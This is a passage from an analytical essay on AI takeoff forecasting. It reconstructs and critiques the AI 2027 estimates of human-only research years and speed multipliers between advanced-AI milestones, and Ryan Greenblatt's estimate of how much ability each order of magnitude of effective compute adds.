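To estimate the gap between the SC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the forecasters guessed what the SC would lack. Based on the cases described earlier, they gave a 15% chance of no gap. If there is a gap, their median is 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

This method doesn't work for higher milestones, because nobody knows what skills separate the best human researcher from a SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead assumed, following Davidson's 2023 report, that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same factor. By definition, the SIAR's lead over the SAR is twice the SAR's lead over an AI that matches the company's median researcher, so going from the SAR to the SIAR should take twice as many doublings as going from that median-level AI to the SAR.

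They assume that the field has done 10 years of research when it automates the median researcher. If it needs h more years to reach the SAR, cumulative research grows by a factor of (10 + h)/10 along the way. Twice as many doublings means growing by the square of that factor, so when the SIAR arrives, cumulative research is

(10 + h) × ((10 + h)/10)² = (10 + h)³/100

and the gap between the SAR and the SIAR is

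(10 + h)³/100 − (10 + h) years.

If h is 5 years, their median, research grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. It then has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, to 33.75 years, a gap of about 19 years. If h is 10, research doubles from 10 years to 20 and then has to quadruple to 80, a gap of 60 years.

The formula doesn't need an estimate of how much better the best researcher is than the median one, because that gap sets the length of both steps and cancels out. The returns to software research, r, also cancel out if they stay constant. But r and h are linked, because better returns would get the field to the SAR sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that h = 5 implies an r of about 4, if the step from median researcher to SAR is worth about a fivefold speedup. That is well above Davidson's 2022 guess of 2 and more than three times the median of 1.2 that he and Houlden later published.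 With h = 10, r is about 2.3.

### Where the inputs come from

The value of h is mostly the 4 years from SC to SAR, plus some time because the forecasters expected the automated median researcher to arrive a little before the SC. They thought the first SC would have only 25th-percentile research taste for the company, but that its coding would make up for this. They put the gap between the two arrivals at up to three calendar months. Because an SC multiplies the pace of research by 5, this should have been up to 15 months of human-only research, but they converted it to up to three years. The mistake has little effect on the median, since adding about half of 15 months to the 4 years still gives something close to 5.

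Another discrepancy has more effect on the upper end of the gap. The forecasters gave h an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, which produces most of the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the gap. They justified the 25 by saying that the 90th percentile for SC to SAR was 20 years, but their own estimate for SC to SAR has a 90th percentile of 10. Using 10 and adding the same three years would have given an upper value of 13 years for h and about 100 years for the gap.

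The units also differ, because the 10 years of past research are years at the 2025 pace, while the gaps are in years of work by the staff a leading company would have in 2027. If that staff did research at twice the 2025 pace, the past research would equal 5 of their years. With h still at 5, the gap would be 30 years instead of 19.

### Ninety-five years to superintelligence

The same formula gives the gap from SIAR to ASI once the forecaster decides how many doublings separate the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the distance at 1.5 times the jump from SAR to SIAR.

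At the median value of h, that jump takes 1.17 doublings, so reaching ASI takes another 1.75 doublings. This multiplies cumulative research by about 3.4, from 33.75 years to 114, a gap of 80 years. The published median is 95 because the forecasters ran a simulation that varied all the inputs, and the high values add more years than the low ones subtract. Without the allowance for falling returns, which raised the distance from 1.25 jumps to 1.5, the gap would be 59 years instead of 80.

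The published 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and it is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent. With 7.5 jumps, the forecasters' upper value, the gap would be almost 15,000 years even with h at its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but they add that software progress could conceivably slow down dramatically before reaching ASI if training compute stayed fixed. Values as high as a million years are a way to represent, in the simulation, the chance that software improvements alone never reach ASI.

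### The four multipliers

The conversion to calendar time uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers: 5 for the SC, 25 for the SAR, 250 for the SIAR and 2,000 for ASI.

The forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to do next. To find the overall effect, the forecasters listed the ways fast, cheap coding would help.

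| Effect of having superhuman coders | Factor |
|---|---|
| The company can give its best project nearly all the compute for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Researchers design smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer bugs, better monitoring and early stopping waste less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical coders share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |
| Combined | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

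The largest factor depends on how companies divide their compute. They usually split it among several teams, because a single team would leave chips idle while it wrote code. If the best team has 20% of the compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving it the rest would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, too little to justify stopping the other teams. An SC would have the next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so a team with all the compute could go nearly five times faster.

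They rounded the result down to 5 and called it a guess. The list leaves out any help the SC would give with choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier. But the same kind of list gave an implausibly high 417 for the SAR. The SAR's figure of 25 comes mainly from the surveys and polls described earlier. The two highest multipliers are extrapolated from the surveyed ratio of 3.25 between the best and median researchers' taste, so they depend on eight people's answers about their colleagues.

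### From human-only years to calendar time

Within each gap, the simulation raises the multiplier gradually from one milestone's value to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they do this "exponentially", which most naturally means that the multiplier grows by the same factor with each equal share of the work. Halfway through the 19 years of human-only research between SAR and SIAR, it would then be √(25 × 250), or about 79.

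Each small piece of the gap takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces gives

T = H(1 − m_A/m_B) / (m_A ln(m_B/m_A))

where H is the gap in human-only years, m_A and m_B are the multipliers at its two ends, and ln is the natural logarithm. From SAR to SIAR, T is 19 × 0.9 / (25 × 2.30), or 0.30 years. From SIAR to ASI, it is 95 × 0.875 / (250 × 2.08), or 0.16 years. This formula is a reconstruction from the published inputs, not one the forecasters printed, but both results match their simulated medians.

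| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Published median, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For SC to SAR, the formula gives 0.40 years if there is a gap, and the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to 0.34 years. If the multiplier instead grew by the same factor every month, SAR to SIAR would take 0.19 years, which doesn't match.

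Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the time from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. Under the formula, 380 human-only years, the top of their interval for the gap, convert to only about 6 calendar years. And their late date for the SIAR is 2034, seven years after the assumed arrival of the SC.

The early part of each gap takes the most time because the multiplier is still low. The first half of the 19 years takes about 82 days and the second half about 26. The multiplier at the start of a gap therefore affects its length more than the multiplier at the end. If the SAR's multiplier were half as large, the company would need 0.48 years to reach the SIAR instead of 0.30. Doubling the SIAR's multiplier would save only about three weeks.

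Each gap is about five times larger than the last, but the 95-year gap takes about half as long to cross as the 19-year one because the multiplier is ten times higher at the start of the larger gap. If the multiplier grew by a smaller factor than the gaps from one milestone to the next, the forecast takeoff would slow down instead of accelerating.

The medians in the table add up to about nine months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median time from SC to ASI at about a year. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because the possible delays are much longer than the possible savings. Their intervals are too narrow because the simulation varied the human-only years but kept the multipliers fixed, which they list as a limitation. Their 90% interval for the SAR's multiplier was 8 to 139. If the SIAR's multiplier were still ten times the SAR's, 19 human-only years would take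 11 months at the low end and under three weeks at the high end.

### Smaller gaps and slower progress

Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates for *AI 2027*. Their combined median for the time from SC to SAR was 0.55 calendar years (interval 0 to 2.1), compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three of them also estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR, assuming that the SAR arrived in 2027. They estimated that people would need 11.5 years to close it without AI (interval 1.75 to 27), but that it would take one calendar year in practice (interval 0.1 to 2.1).

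So they thought the gap was smaller than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but that crossing it would take more than three times as long. Dividing 11.5 years by one year gives an average multiplier of about 11.5, less than half the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for the start of the gap. To get one year from the formula, the SAR's multiplier would have to be about 4.5, lower than *AI 2027* allows even for an SC. This comparison is rough, because the two medians come from three people and may not reflect any one person's view. But it suggests that the disagreement was mainly about how much AI would speed up research.

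In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) gave an explanation for FutureSearch's slower forecasts that fits this. They argued that experiments take weeks, months or years to produce results, and that researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and colleagues to make good decisions. Human researchers also wait for experiments, so the waiting doesn't widen the gap measured in years of human-only research, but it limits how much faster an AI can go. They also doubted that leading companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, because consumer products bring in revenue. The conversion to calendar time leaves out that possibility, because the multiplier describes what a company could achieve if it used its AI for research.

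### An experiment nobody will run

No company with an SC would make its researchers work without it for four years, let alone 19, so the human-only estimates can never be tested directly. A company could roughly estimate the multiplier by having a few teams work without AI for a month and comparing them with the rest. But that wouldn't measure the gap, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

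The calendar time between two milestones doesn't determine the human-only gap either. If a SAR arrived about five months after an SC, the gap could have been 4 human-only years crossed at an average of ten times the human pace, or 2 years crossed at five times. The date depends only on the ratio of the gap to the multiplier, so someone who thinks both are twice as large as they should be can accept the same forecast. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong critique, thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. He thought the errors didn't quite cancel and expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

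Past progress is an imperfect substitute for the experiment. People crossed earlier gaps with little help from AI, but they did so while the supply of chips and researchers was growing quickly. To convert that history into human-only years, a forecaster has to decide how much of the progress came from that growth, which is disputed.

### Intuition in place of data

Forecasters have no experiment to rely on, so they have to estimate the numbers by judgment. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes the model as a series of "intuitive leaps", each depending on the one before, so confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any single step. The critic thought the model was better than one he could have built, but he didn't think it was strong evidence for any particular year.

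Kokotajlo and Lifland largely concede the premise. A disclaimer they added in December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also didn't have time to estimate each input separately, so one or the other chose each number, and they describe the overall forecast as closer to Kokotajlo's view than Lifland's. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped to decide how far apart the milestones were in the story, but that it mainly explained the group's reasoning. Changing the speed of takeoff would have meant rewriting much of the scenario.

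The human-only figures rely on intuition, and being open about that doesn't make them more reliable. But they let a reader replace one input and see what changes. The usual alternative, guessing the calendar time directly, hides the same guesses. The weakest input is probably the half jump for extending an AI's superiority to every field. When asked in the comments why it had so little support, Lifland said that long projects would teach an AI general planning and acting skills, and that an AI that learned from very little data could pick up the rest quickly. The forecasters hadn't justified it more fully because they "didn't get around to it".

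### Amdahl's law and the size of the gap

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than 100 times faster. The critic argued that this made multipliers like 250 and 2,000 implausible, because building AI involves many activities, from cleaning data to managing training runs, and a few of them were sure to be hard to automate.

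Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, choosing better experiments could more than double the rate of progress, because each experiment would yield more. The critic replied that research isn't just the product of two factors, and that better choices can't make up for every slow activity.

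Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer, which persuaded the critic to drop this objection. According to *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic's follow-up post, Greenblatt pointed out that each milestone describes the AI's weakest relevant skill. An AI that can't do one essential part of AI research isn't a SAR, however good it is at the rest. Even at activities where a SAR is no better than a person, it is 30 times faster, so an activity that takes 1% of human research time would limit the speedup to 3,000 times, not 100. Only a shortage of something other than labour, such as compute, could hold progress below that.

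The critic accepted that he had misread the milestones, but said he might now raise his estimates of how long people would take to reach them. His objection does apply to those estimates, because activities that are hard to automate make it harder to build an AI that has mastered them, even though they don't slow that AI down once it exists. If the last few activities are very difficult, the 4 years from SC to SAR could be much too short. The definitions also place some of the difficulty before the SC, which has to manage long coding projects and must be built without help from an AI of that quality.

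The critic still found the largest multipliers hard to believe. A commenter asked him to imagine a company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, each no better than the median American machine-learning researcher and working at a hundredth of normal speed. The commenter argued that if this company would progress much more slowly than OpenAI, then a company with faster, better and more numerous researchers should progress much more quickly. The argument supports a multiplier well above 1, but the two cases aren't symmetrical, because very slow researchers leave chips idle, and once faster researchers keep every chip busy, further gains have to come from getting more out of each experiment.

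### Discoveries people could never make

Kokotajlo and Lifland note that an advanced AI might make discoveries that people never would, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The human-only time and the multiplier would then both be infinite, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful calendar time.

They say they aren't sure how to handle discoveries that people could never make. Their scenario shows the multiplier reaching a million by 2035, and they suggest reading this as a kind of average. AI might be a thousand times faster than people in some areas, much faster in others and infinitely faster in a few. But an ordinary average that includes an infinite value is infinite, however rare that value is. The suggestion works only if people could reach the same ability by a longer route that avoids those discoveries, in which case the human-only time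 was always finite.

That may be enough for the gaps on the ladder. As with the chess programs discussed earlier, people don't have to match a superintelligence to build one. The imaginary staff only have to find training methods that produce it, and they have decades to experiment and are allowed to study the AI they already have.

The cumulative-research formula can't show whether human-only research could ever reach ASI. It assumes that each doubling of research brings the same gain, so it gives a finite number of years for every gap, even one that people could never close. The forecast comes closest to allowing for that possibility with the interval that ends at a million years.

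## Measuring gaps in effective compute

Companies are already trying to increase effective compute, and forecasters can estimate its growth from past models, whereas human-only years describe an experiment that no company will run. But forecasters also need to estimate how much ability each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds once AI has reached the level of the best humans. Ryan Greenblatt proposed an estimate in a June 2025 post for Redwood Research that he called more speculative and confusing than his usual writing.

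### What one order of magnitude buys

A better algorithm can make an AI cheaper to run, so the company can run more copies, or it can make the AI faster or smarter. Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a rank among human professionals that is 20 times better. An AI that was the 1,000th best software engineer would become the 50th best. He thinks the factor of 20 holds from any starting point in roughly the top quarter of a profession. For an AI that already matches the best human, another OOM is like going from the best person on one Earth to the best person across 20 Earths.

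Greenblatt doesn't derive the factors of 3 and 1.25. He offers the bundle as a trade-off that a company could probably achieve, not necessarily the best one. He later explained that a company would gain little by putting everything into skill, because it would waste the many discoveries that make an AI cheaper or faster without making it smarter. He expects a pure focus on skill to yield perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, compared with the 1.2 he assumes for the bundle. Extra copies are also useful for work that splits easily into parts. And a company trying to fit several generations of models into one year would have to shorten its training runs, which favours smaller and faster models.

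The rate applies only to gains from better algorithms after AI has fully automated AI research. Greenblatt thinks the returns at today's level of ability are probably much lower.

### Six orders of magnitude, counted in ranks

To work out what his median guess of six OOMs in a year would mean, Greenblatt starts from the workforce described earlier, which has 20,000 instances running at 50 times human speed. Each is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. In similar professions, each might be about as good as the 100th-best human after some time to adapt.

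Six OOMs multiply the number of copies by 3^6, which he rounds up to 1,000, and their speed by 1.25^6, or about 4. The result is 20 million instances at 200 times human speed, equivalent to the labour of 4 billion people. Without the rounding, the result is 15 million instances at about 190 times human speed, equivalent to 2.8 billion people, which is the same order of magnitude.

The rank improves by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million, which is nearly eight OOMs. An AI that starts as the 100th best in its profession needs two of those OOMs to become the best. The rest make it as good as the best person from about a million Earths. In AI research, where it starts tenth, it ends about one OOM higher.

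Greenblatt thinks such a workforce would vastly outcompete the rest of the world at mental work. He gives it about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as a fairly extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). He says he is very uncertain about this and could change his mind.

### The same six orders of magnitude in standard deviations

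Greenblatt prefers a version that replaces the factor of 20 in rank with 1.2 SDs and keeps the copies and the speed the same. The AI starts about 0.5 SDs below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below in other fields, which corresponds to ranking tenth and 100th in a profession of two million. Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs, so the AI ends up between 6 and 7 SDs above the best human.

In a profession of that size, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so the AI would be at about 11. The best person from 400,000 Earths would be at 7 SDs, and Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends between 7 and 9. If the bell curve held that far, finding someone at 11 SDs would take more than 10^21 Earths. Both versions start from the same AI and apply the same six OOMs, yet the best person from a million Earths is only a little over 2 SDs above the best person on this one.

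They differ because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. In the rank version, the fraction of people who are better than the AI shrinks by the same factor with every OOM. After N OOMs it is proportional to

10^(−aN)

where a is a constant, about 1.3 for a factor of 20. In the SD version it falls roughly as

10^(−(aN)²)

with a different constant, so each OOM removes a larger share of the remaining rivals than the one before. On the bell curve, 1.2 SDs are worth a factor of about 20 only from the 93rd percentile to around the 99.7th. For an AI that starts 1 SD below the best of two million people, the first OOM is already worth a factor of about 280, and the sixth is worth more than 300,000.

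The versions therefore differ both before and after the AI reaches the level of the best human. Greenblatt thinks the SD version is probably too fast near the top of the human range, judging by how long past AIs took to cross that range. He thinks the rank version is more accurate there but too slow beyond that range.

### The example of Go

To support the last point, he imagines developers building the best Go program they can with 10^25 FLOP. He guesses that it would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

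If each OOM multiplies the number of Earths by 20, 3 OOMs would make the program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, and matching the best player from a billion Earths would take about 7 OOMs. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, 3 OOMs are enough to match the best from a billion. The program would then equal the best player from 5 billion to 30 billion Earths if Earth has between 100,000 and a million Go players, the range Greenblatt uses elsewhere in the post.

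The example favours SDs over most of Greenblatt's range, except at the top. If the program were 8 OOMs past the best human, the rank version would give 26 billion Earths, which is also more than a billion. But Greenblatt suspects that for some programs no number of Earths would be enough, because physical limits on the brain cap human ability. If so, ranks can't describe those programs at all. SDs still can, but only if they no longer stand for actual people. Greenblatt treats them as an extrapolation of whatever underlying quality varies between people, beyond the level any person could have.

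### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt bases his estimate on exams that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both took. He converted each model's percentile among human test takers into SDs, then subtracted GPT-3.5's score from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.4 on the verbal GRE, and 1.9 on a high school calculus exam, an average of 1.2. He puts the difference in effective compute between the two models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

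The spread between exams, from 0.5 to 1.9, is wider than the uncertainty about compute. GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on one GRE section, so the measured gain on that section may be too low. The exams test school and university applicants, far below the level at which Greenblatt wants to use the result.

His next evidence is stronger in that respect. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were o1-preview, o1 and o3. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, each model was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. The gains were also closer to equal when measured in SDs than in rank.

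One commenter objected that the tenfold steps count only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. They leave out the earlier stage of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, which also takes a great deal of compute. The commenter supposed, for the sake of argument, that o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Then o1 would have used a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, and o1-preview a hundredth. If pretraining took 1 unit of compute for each model, the totals were 1.01 units for o1-preview, 1.1 for o1 and 2 for o3. Total compute therefore only doubled, a rise of about 0.3 OOMs, while ability rose by 2 SDs, which is almost 7 SDs per OOM.

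Greenblatt replied that his figure was only a mild underestimate. The early reasoning models had far less reinforcement learning than was ideal for contest problems, so most of the gain came from adding more, and he thinks a company that scaled up both stages of training in the best ratio would have seen similar steps. He added that the error could also run the other way, because the first rounds of reinforcement learning may have been unusually productive. He seems right about the figure of 7, which mostly reflects how unbalanced the earlier training was. But a computer can check the answers to contest problems, and an OOM of reinforcement learning might help less where nobody can score the result.

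### Brains and Go

Two other comparisons suggest much higher returns. Among people, a brain one SD larger than average has about 12% more volume and is associated with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. Making a brain ten times larger would take about 20 steps of 12%, so if brain volume corresponds to training compute, an OOM of compute is worth about 6 SDs of IQ.

Greenblatt lists several corrections, most of which lower the result. Developers usually train a ten times larger AI model on about ten times more data, so it takes about a hundred times more compute. That cuts the estimate to 3 SDs per OOM. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron. If the number of connections grew at a rate halfway between linear and quadratic in volume, 12% more volume would mean 19% more connections. He gives the result as 5 SDs per OOM, but his method yields 4. Age and genes might make brains both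 smaller and less able, in which case size itself has a smaller effect than the correlation suggests. One correction would raise the estimate, because people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, while larger AI models usually do.

He ends with a range of 2 to 6 SDs and says he doesn't put much weight on it. That seems wise, because the evidence concerns differences of about 12% between people, and he has to extrapolate from them to a factor of ten. The range still raises his best guess, and he expects AI's returns to move closer to the brain's once AI is well past human level.

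The other comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of about 1.9 SDs from slightly less than three times the compute, which implies roughly 4 SDs per OOM.

Timing progress within a single run can make it look too fast, because developers adjust the training along the way and the network's size suits some stages better than others. The final version was larger and apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels. Greenblatt also believes, on circumstantial evidence, that the original AlphaGo crossed the human range much more slowly. His final estimate is 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, though he thinks it might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search through possible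 moves while playing. The lack of search may matter a lot for AI research, where an AI can't easily simulate the consequences of a choice.

His 1.2 is a weighted average of about 1, from language models, and much higher numbers from brains and Go, which he gives little weight. He also reasons that if AI has automated all of AI research, the returns to effective compute were probably relatively high. But he says he would be sympathetic to a lower figure, especially if no important new method appears.

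### Measurements since 2025

The newest model Greenblatt included was o3, from April 2025. One commenter on the post collected results from a virology test that ranks models against human experts. GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile and o3 at the 94th, with four models in between, and the commenter calculated a gain of 0.90 SDs a year. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, this is 0.75 SDs per OOM. But the commenter dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, and OpenAI announced it that November. With the later date, the same calculation gives about 1.1 SDs a year, or 0.95 per OOM. If Anson Ho is right that software alone adds an OOM a year, the growth in chips would bring the total above 1.2 OOMs a year and lower both per-OOM figures.

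The virology result is more useful than the exams because it compares AI with experts in a profession. But it is one test with six models, and the last of them still fell short of the best experts.

Another comment in the same discussion used METR's time horizons, wildly guessing that each doubling of the horizon was worth 0.7 SDs among software engineers, or about 1.2 SDs a year at the pace of the time. Progress on that measure later sped up. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. At 0.7 SDs per doubling, that would give 1.9 to 2.1 SDs a year, or 1.6 to 1.75 per OOM if effective compute still grew by 1.2 OOMs a year.

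That is a weak basis for raising the estimate. Faster progress might mean that each OOM yields a larger gain or that companies are adding OOMs faster, and the time horizon can't show which. The commenter doubted that the conversion meant much, since AIs were worse than mediocre professionals at long tasks and had a different mix of skills. Thomas Kwa of METR suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to set even one parameter of his own model, and that rougher estimates of more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, would be more useful.

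*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence on whether the gain per OOM stays constant. It combined many tests of different difficulty into one scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ability on this scale rose linearly over time, although the method used no information about dates or compute. If effective compute grew at a steady rate over the same period, each OOM added about the same amount of ability. The scale isn't tied to human SDs, so it can't be used to tell whether that amount was 0.6 SDs or 2. It also covers only the range that existing tests can measure.

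### The taste slope

The AI Futures Model makes the same kind of conversion, but only for research taste. Its developers define the taste slope as the number of SDs of taste that an AI gains per OOM. They estimated it from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. If AIs took two OOMs to get from the median person to the top one, 3.1 SDs higher, the slope for that measure would be 1.55 SDs per OOM.

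The value they chose can be worked out from a formula in the December 2025 announcement. With Lifland's median parameters, the AI Futures Project says that if nothing but taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI R&D uplift would take 20% longer than the one before. It gives the calculation as

2^((0.315/0.248) − 1) = 1.2

The 0.315 measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, so an OOM multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77. Under the model's assumption that each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, an OOM is worth about 1.35 SDs. This reconstruction leaves out the model's limit on taste.

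The result is close to Greenblatt's 1.2, but the agreement is limited support because both estimates rest on the same type of evidence and could be wrong for the same reason. Neither is based on measurements of research taste. A slope taken from exams, games or contests applies to taste only if AI learns to choose experiments about as fast as it learned those other skills, and Greenblatt's trials suggested that taste was improving more slowly than general agentic ability.

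*AI 2027* implied a much steeper slope. It forecast that each doubling of uplift would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. If ideas became harder to find at the rate the new model assumes, that speedup would require taste to double 0.65 times for each doubling of effective compute, or about 3.5 SDs per OOM. This is within Greenblatt's ranges for brains and Go but far above anything he found for language models. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between its old and new estimates of whether progress would accelerate to the slope. The four reasons it gave in April 2026 for bringing its dates forward all concern coding, and none involves a change to the slope.

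Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal is a more direct measure, since it scores taste on AI research tasks. Plotting the scores of several generations of models against their effective compute would give a slope without relying on Go or the LSAT.

### Timing the passage from median to best

Greenblatt also suggests a method that doesn't use OOMs. The forecaster measures how long AI takes to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few, and uses this as a unit.

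Suppose AI takes two years at the ordinary pace of progress to go from matching the company's median employee to matching its best few researchers. If AI research makes five ordinary years of progress in the first year after full automation, the AI gains 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 more gaps of the same size. In a field of two million, the company's median employee might be 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it, so each gap is 3 SDs and the AI gains 7.5 SDs. This is almost the same as the 7.2 SDs from the other method, although Greenblatt chose the two years for illustration.

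The forecaster has to correct for AI's help with research while it moves from the level of the median human researcher to that of the best. If AI crossed this gap during 2027 while progress ran three times faster than normal, the gap would equal three years of normal progress, not one. Five years of normal progress would then add only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs, instead of the five gaps the forecaster would get without the correction. Greenblatt notes that this method makes a fast takeoff more likely if full automation comes early, because AI would have crossed the human range in fewer years of normal progress.

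At 1.2 OOMs a year, a passage that takes two ordinary years corresponds to 1.25 SDs per OOM, and one that takes three corresponds to 0.83. The length of the passage can therefore be used in place of the exchange rate, and a company could observe it directly. Unlike data from exams and Go, it would also be based on the relevant people and work.

Nobody can use the method until AI has nearly finished the passage. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tested on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. That standard may not match the level of an AI company's median employee, but if AI hasn't yet reached that level, where the passage starts, nobody can say how long the passage takes. Results like TasteVal's, in which a model beat the best expert, suggest that AI has already passed the starting level in taste,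 which is one part of the job. A company that timed taste alone might therefore date the start of the passage years earlier than one that timed all of an employee's work.

### From milestones to orders of magnitude

A forecaster can use these rates to convert the highest milestones into OOMs, though neither Greenblatt nor the AI Futures Project set out the conversion in this form. Greenblatt's company gap is 3 SDs, which puts a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) at twice that, or 6 SDs, above the best researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is compared with a whole profession. If the best of two million people is 5 SDs above the median, ASI is 10 SDs above the best.

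| SDs gained per OOM | OOMs from the best researcher to a SIAR | OOMs from the best human to ASI | SDs gained in six OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

The middle row uses Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM. The lowest rate, 0.6, is half of that and a little below what the virology test suggests. The highest, 2, is the low end of his ranges for brains and Go. If a company gained his median of six OOMs in its first year of full automation, it would pass a SIAR but fall short of ASI at his rate. At 0.6 it would get a little over halfway to a SIAR, and at 2 it would pass ASI. Ho gave even five OOMs of software progress in a year only about a 15% chance, and so would expect the company to miss the SIAR in the first year even at Greenblatt's rate.

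These estimates assume the SD version. If each OOM instead improved the AI's rank twentyfold, the same SIAR would be about 15 OOMs above the best researcher and the ASI about 34 above the best human. Greenblatt rejects the rank version at these capability levels, and the Go example gives some support for doing so, but the choice between versions changes the distances more than any plausible error in the slope.

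Five OOMs are about four years of progress at the ordinary rate of 1.2 OOMs a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the same gap was 19 human-only years. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because ordinary years, unlike human-only ones, include the usual growth in chips and researchers.

The table also mixes SDs from different populations, which are different units. Greenblatt admits to doing this, since he estimates the gain per OOM partly from exams like the SAT and applies it within professions. He thinks the error is small next to the others, but it might not be. If a profession's members differ in ability only half as much as people who take the SAT, a gain of 1 SD on the exam would be 2 SDs within the profession, enough to move a forecaster from around the middle row of the table to the bottom one. The ASI column has a further problem, because the AI Futures Project measures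 ASI against its imaginary population of trained SAT takers.

A forecaster can avoid SDs entirely for the SIAR. In the AI Futures Model, an SIAR needs about 14 times the top researcher's taste. Taste grows as effective compute to the power 0.248, so going from the top researcher's level to the SIAR's takes 4.6 OOMs of effective compute. This estimate depends on that exponent and on the assumed ratio between top and median researchers, but not on how many colleagues the survey's respondents had in mind. The same method doesn't work for ASI, because the model simulates only coding and research taste.

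## How far ability can rise above the best human researchers

The distances to the highest milestones matter only if AI can improve that far. Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that skill at selecting experiments, or research taste, could reach at least 1,000 times the level of the top humans, before counting any gains from better coding. By their other estimates, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) needs about 10.6 times the top researcher's taste. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is another 1.25 jumps of that size beyond the SIAR, which puts it at about 200 times the top researcher's taste. A ceiling of 1,000 times would leave room for both milestones, a ceiling of 100 would rule out ASI, and a ceiling of 10 would rule out the SIAR too.

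### The argument for a thousandfold

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the differences in taste described earlier, between a company's top and median researchers and between the company's median researcher and the worldwide median. These differences don't shrink near the top, so the forecasters see no sign that the best living researcher is close to a limit. It would be a coincidence if the limit were exactly at the top of the measured range.

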